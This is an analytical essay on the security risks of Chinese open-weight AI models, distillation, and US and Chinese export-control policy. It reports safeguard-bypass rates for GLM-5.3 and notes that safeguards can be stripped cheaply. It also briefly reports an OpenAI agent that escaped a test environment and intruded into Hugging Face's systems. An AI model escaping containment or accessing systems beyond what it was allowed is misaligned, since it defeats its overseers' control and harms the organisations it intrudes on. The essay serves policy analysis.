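Fasano and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. This comparison again comes from a competitor, but it fits Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attacks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape."

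In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe was already worried about the previous model. Saxe argues that no single difficult task limits most cybercrime. Criminals have to break into a network, stay there unnoticed and spread to other machines, and a privately run model could help them with all these steps, even if it is mediocre at discovering new flaws. If Saxe is right, ExploitBench measures only part of the danger.

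Price matters for the same reason. UK AISI estimated that a long run in one of its networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who does not care which company they hack could try DeepSeek's weaker model on 70 networks for the price of one attempt with Opus.

The House committees' November report links breaches at South Korean banks to a DeepSeek model. If the link is right, it is more direct evidence of harm than any benchmark, but it would not show how much the model added. To determine that, investigators would need to know which steps the attackers could not have managed with ordinary hacking tools or another model.

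Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, thinks the alarm is greater than the evidence supports. Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and argued that this weakens the case for banning open models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that human researchers can also find, without such a model, many of the flaws that Mythos finds.

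DeepLearning.AI, the education company founded by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, also favours open releases. Its newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm "may exceed the threat", citing Kimi K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution even once. Although that was reasonable evidence about K3, it is a poor guide to GLM-5.3, which scored far higher on the same benchmark and went on to build 50 working exploits in Anthropic's tests.

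Lambert's point is stronger, but the lack of known attacks is hard to interpret. Anthropic was able to document criminals and spies using Claude because they were using its service. Nobody has comparable records for a model running on an attacker's own server, and a victim who finds malicious code usually can't tell which model wrote it. Five or six weeks is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to report on it. The lack of known attacks does count against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence against Saxe's expectation that GLM-5.3 would make ordinary cybercrime somewhat easier.

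### When withholding a model helps

In July 2026 Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its systems by an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test environment. Closed models refused to help, so the company used GLM-5.2. An investigator has to show the model the intruder's code and commands, which presumably looks to a filter much like preparing an attack. If every capable model had been closed, Hugging Face would have had to wait for a developer to approve its request or use a weaker model.

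Attackers benefit from open weights for the same reason, so the effect of withholding a model depends on what each side can use instead. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3, which did better on the same hacking tests, on 27 July. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 closed and Moonshot had released K3 anyway, attackers would have waited 41 days for something at least as good. Hugging Face needed a model during those 41 days. Withholding GLM-5.2 would have improved security only slightly, and it would have done some harm to defenders.

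Keeping GLM-5.3 closed, by contrast, would probably have denied attackers that level of capability for at least two months after its weights came out, since Irregular still had no better result from any other open-weight model at the end of October. The members of Glasswing would have lost almost nothing, because they already had Mythos. Volunteers who maintain open-source software outside the programme would have lost a good tool, which is why Z.ai argues that advanced defensive models should not belong to a few closed companies. Withholding mainly delays attackers when the model is well ahead of anything they can download and most defenders can get an equivalent elsewhere, but mainly delays defenders when a rival is about to publish something as good or closed labs turn defenders away.

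A piece in Lawfare argues that keeping such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run one at home. The short lag supports the advice to prepare, but even a temporary delay is useful because preparation takes time.

### Biological misuse

The evidence on biology is much thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards even though it wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

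GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, close to Mythos Preview's 93. But making a biological weapon takes materials and laboratory skill as well as knowledge, and the test does not measure those. UK AISI says its results on hacking support no conclusions about other abilities, so the lag of four to seven months can't be assumed to apply to biology. A similar lag there would be less useful to defenders, because developing a vaccine usually takes longer than fixing a flaw in a browser.

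### What Chinese labs do before publishing

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, citing safety. It first gave the model to selected partners, and promised to audit some open-source projects and limit the model's most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner took the delay as a sign that Chinese labs were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

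Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring work only if the operator of the server running the model keeps them on. The training is built into the weights, but the officially released version refused nothing when Irregular tested it. This result and the failure rates Anthropic reported suggest that the two weeks did little to make the published model safer.

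Wagner may still be right about the direction. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, and by then UK AISI and CAISI had already found that its safeguards allowed exploit development. Z.ai at least acknowledged that publishing a model can be dangerous. Judging by GLM-5.3, the safety work promised for GLM-5.4 will benefit outsiders mostly through any flaws Z.ai's partners fix before it publishes the weights.

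## Can the United States or China restrict these models, and should they?

No American law could have made Z.ai hold back GLM-5.3's weights for longer than two weeks, and none can recall the copies. Washington can limit the chips available to train the next model and restrict who in the United States uses it. Beijing has direct power over the labs, and in October 2026 it proposed rules for using that power.

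### What American law can reach

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, but it did not cover published weights, as Cheung and Wang explain. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, two days before it was due to take effect, and has not replaced it. In March 2026 it also withdrew a draft rule on global chip exports, according to GMT8 Press' *Industry Alert Delayed, Trump Administration Withdraws Draft Global Export Ban*. The Commerce Department said it would not return to the Biden framework, which it called "cumbersome, overreaching, and potentially disastrous."

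Zhang and Xu, the Chinese legal scholars who described open weights as a digital public good, write that uploading a model to Hugging Face counts as publishing it under US law, so American regulators find it hard to block the model's spread.

The Commerce Department has far more power over a closed American model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses and government users in allied countries. The order worked because Anthropic still held the weights. It also gave America's allies a good reason to want models that nobody can switch off, and the paper recommends open weights as one hedge against a repeat.

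### Have chip controls failed?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) takes DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that export controls alone cannot prevent a country from building highly capable models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, arguing that they had spurred Chinese competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the controls in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that R1 fitted the usual fall in the cost of AI, and that far more powerful systems would need millions of chips, which controls could still keep from China. Both have money at stake, since the controls reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Anthropic's rivals.

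China has much less computing power than the United States. According to Epoch AI data cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent. China's share is therefore a fifth of America's, which is four times what Liang reportedly told investors but still a severe handicap. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Kimi K3 now runs on Alibaba's and Huawei's chips. This helps Moonshot serve customers, but the company has not disclosed which chips it used for training.

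Chinese labs have also been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

How much this slows the labs will depend on enforcement. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months. Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

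R1 and K3 therefore show that Chinese labs could build strong models despite the controls, though the labs might have moved faster with more chips. Tighter controls could make strong open-weight models rarer, but they probably won't make the labs keep those models closed, since a lab short of chips has one more reason to let others run its model.

### How much did the labs copy?

To distil a model, a lab sends it a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, preferably including the step-by-step reasoning. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building "a sophisticated internal platform" to covertly distil American models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The House Homeland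 Security Committee and the China committee say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs.

In October, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how the company responded. Anthropic stopped users from editing the conversation history to draw out the model's reasoning, built a system to detect bulk extraction, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. It says outsiders can now extract 90 to 99 per cent less reasoning text. The company admits that these measures cost it revenue and may disrupt legitimate customers. It wants other American providers to adopt similar defences, since distillers can otherwise move to a less protected service.

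This is fairly good evidence that people distil American models on a large scale. The House committees go further and find that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, doubts that distillation can explain away Kimi K3's performance. OpenAI would benefit if people believed that it could, so his doubt deserves some weight. Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation, and that it is becoming less important because labs are changing how they train models. For example, a model that learns by attempting programming tasks and checking whether the code runs depends less on another model's answers.

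If Ball and Lambert are right, blocking distillation will protect American companies' property but won't put Chinese labs much further behind. The case for penalties would then rest on fairness to those companies more than on safety.

### Washington's options

Axios reported in July 2026, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, that the administration had considered several indirect bans the year before. The Commerce Department looked at adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List and drafted supply-chain rules aimed at their models. The White House considered letting companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans, but some of those officials have since left.

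A ban on American use would protect companies from hidden triggers and from reliance on a Chinese supplier for the next version. It would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals would ignore a rule about downloads. Law-abiding companies would lose cheap models they can run on their own hardware. Uren opposes a ban for these reasons and because GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate an intrusion into its systems. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition." Gomes expects that restrictions without a good alternative would push users towards services that are harder to monitor.

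Putting a lab on the Entity List would not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models. Z.ai is already on the list, under its former name Zhipu, and Americans still download GLM. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, so it mainly makes it harder for the lab to buy chips and software, though cautious corporate lawyers may advise against using a listed company's model. Treasury sanctions could go further by stopping large American hosts from making the commercial agreement that the Kimi K3 licence requires. As of mid-October, the administration had not listed any lab over distillation.

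Congress has concentrated on chips and government purchasing, and the chip measures have support in both parties. In August, two senators introduced a bipartisan package on export controls and China's AI capabilities, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed tougher chip restrictions for the annual defence bill, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. His was the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but Congress had not yet passed the package.

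| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule on overseas data centres | Requires licences for advanced chips that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and targets remote access | Agreed for the defence bill, not enacted |
| Chip Security Act | Requires tracking or inventory checks of exported AI chips | Agreed for the defence bill, not enacted |
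| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Agreed for the defence bill, not enacted |
| Section 1651 | Keeps Chinese models and their derivatives out of the Defense Department | In the Senate's proposed defence bill, not enacted |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bars Chinese models, and software built on them, from federal agencies | Introduced in the House on 1 October |

Nvidia lobbied successfully in 2025 to keep a similar chip measure out of the defence bill. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks complained that Huang now claimed to support the legislation Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing.

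The procurement measures make more sense than a general ban, since a hidden trigger in a military system could do far more damage than one in a restaurant app. Section 1651 covers models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones, including by distillation, so Anysphere presumably could not sell the Pentagon its Composer 2 model, which it built on Kimi. But this provision will be hard to police, because a less well-known company might not know or disclose what its model came from. Zhou expects such rules to discourage contractors from using Chinese models even in work for private customers.

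If suppliers had to disclose which model their product uses, a hospital could avoid Chinese models, or at least find and replace one when researchers discovered a flaw. One of the five headings in the House committees' recommendations is "know what is running." Disclosure is much less burdensome than a ban and leaves the choice with the customer, but it would not stop anyone from using a model for an attack.

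The other headings are building an American alternative, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, imposing costs on illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. An American alternative is the most promising answer to dependence on Chinese models, because companies choose them largely for their price and would have little reason to reject an equally good American one. Reflection AI, an American startup, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion at a time, which makes it relatively cheap to run. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection and benefits when more companies run models on Nvidia chips.

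But an American open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would be just as useful to criminals. The committees want better American open models but also warn that people can strip a published model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. A lab could address both concerns by publishing models that are good at ordinary business tasks and keeping its best hacking model closed, though this is difficult when business tasks and hacking rely on the same programming skill.

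### What Beijing's draft would require

Xi ended his July 2026 speech by urging better protection against a loss of control over AI. By then Chinese officials had begun discussing limits with the labs. The Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found no published regulation behind the reports, but advised businesses that rely on Chinese open models to keep a backup.

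Chinese scholars had been proposing tiered controls. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers register basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publication of any model whose weights could help someone make components of chemical or biological weapons, or find system vulnerabilities.

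A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China with them and the United States already has stronger models. The point about computing power may be true of a national-scale attack, but a criminal needs much less computing power, as UK AISI's cheap attack runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro showed.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of controlled exports. The catalogue has one list of technologies that nobody may export and a longer list of restricted ones, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which translates parts of the draft, explains that exporters would need a licence for a large model that meets any one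 of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations when exported.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would qualify on size alone if Moonshot had not already published it. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also ban the export of models trained on what China calls "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data," whatever their size.

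Published weights would stay outside the controls. A new open-weight release that met one of the tests would need a licence, but the ministry lists such releases among the cases eligible for automatic licensing. The licence may be a formality, but it would still give officials a regular opportunity to refuse if they became more worried about a particular model.

Foreigners could still use restricted models through an API, a website or an app without an export licence. This exemption has a safety benefit, since the developer can monitor its API and ban users. But if licences for weights became hard to get, foreign companies would have to send their data to servers run by Chinese firms to use the models, and Beijing could cut off their access.

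The licensing rules were still a draft when Token Runner checked them on 28 October, and the ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Since 16 October, companies have already had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting a listed technology, but registration is not a licence. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had registered for open-source release and overseas licensing. MiniMax confirmed this for some of its models in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange, while DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, so registration did not open a new market to the company.

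Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, after the registration duty began. The duty has evidently not stopped flagship releases.

The draft's rules on hacking are harder to interpret. They would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). GLM-5.3 can write malicious code, but Z.ai did not build it only for that. Officials could read the entry broadly enough to block the release of almost any strong programming model, or they could apply it only to specialised hacking tools, in which case Z.ai's next model might still qualify for an automatic licence.

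### What would make Beijing close its models?

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Chinese officials to forbid the publication of open-weight models, because officials already watch the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help someone make a pathogen seems more likely to change their minds. Even then, they might demand better safeguards instead. They may also think they have time to act, because American labs are ahead and will probably encounter new dangers first.

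Webster published this on 17 August and asked whether officials would accept an open model as capable as Mythos. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than two weeks later, and Anthropic then found that the model built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview. Beijing allowed the release, but seven weeks later the ministries proposed licences, citing software that could attack critical infrastructure. This fits Webster's expectation that Beijing would try targeted measures before a ban, although the talks with the labs had started before GLM-5.3 existed.

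The three tests for large models fit Webster's account less well. A model can be very large, or rank in the world's top ten, without being dangerous. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, offers a better explanation in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report on the draft in the state newspaper Global Times. Cui says the catalogue helps stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. The same draft covers solar cells, where China leads and accidents are not a concern. Beijing may therefore close its models because they have become valuable, even without a disaster.

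### Room for a shared rule

Both governments have reason to keep strong hacking tools away from criminals, who attack both Chinese and American companies. In September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI, where they can discuss this, and a channel for reporting incidents. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which also reported the dialogue and the channel.

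A workable rule would have to be narrow. Labs in both countries could test each model's ability to build exploits before publishing its weights. If a model passed an agreed threshold, the lab would delay publication for a fixed period so that defenders could fix software flaws first. Neither government would have to stop using such models, which makes this easier to accept than a limit on what labs may build. Each could also check the other's compliance to some extent, since anyone can test a model once its weights are public. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published it, so it is also possible to test a foreign model in advance.

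The United States would first need legal power over published weights, or at least a binding promise from its own labs. Beijing would have to apply its controls to dangerous releases at home as well as abroad, because an export licence does not protect anyone from a criminal inside China. Both sides would have to keep the rule separate from the trade dispute. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were pressing Trump on AI export controls while Xi was visiting in September, and Chinese officials may suspect that any safety threshold Washington proposes is meant to hold their labs back.

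Gomes wants a much more ambitious system, with an international body loosely modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and chips that can verify what their owners run on them. But older chips without this feature would remain in use for years. Delaying the release of models that fail a hacking test would require no new hardware, and Z.ai has already tried a two-week delay on its own.
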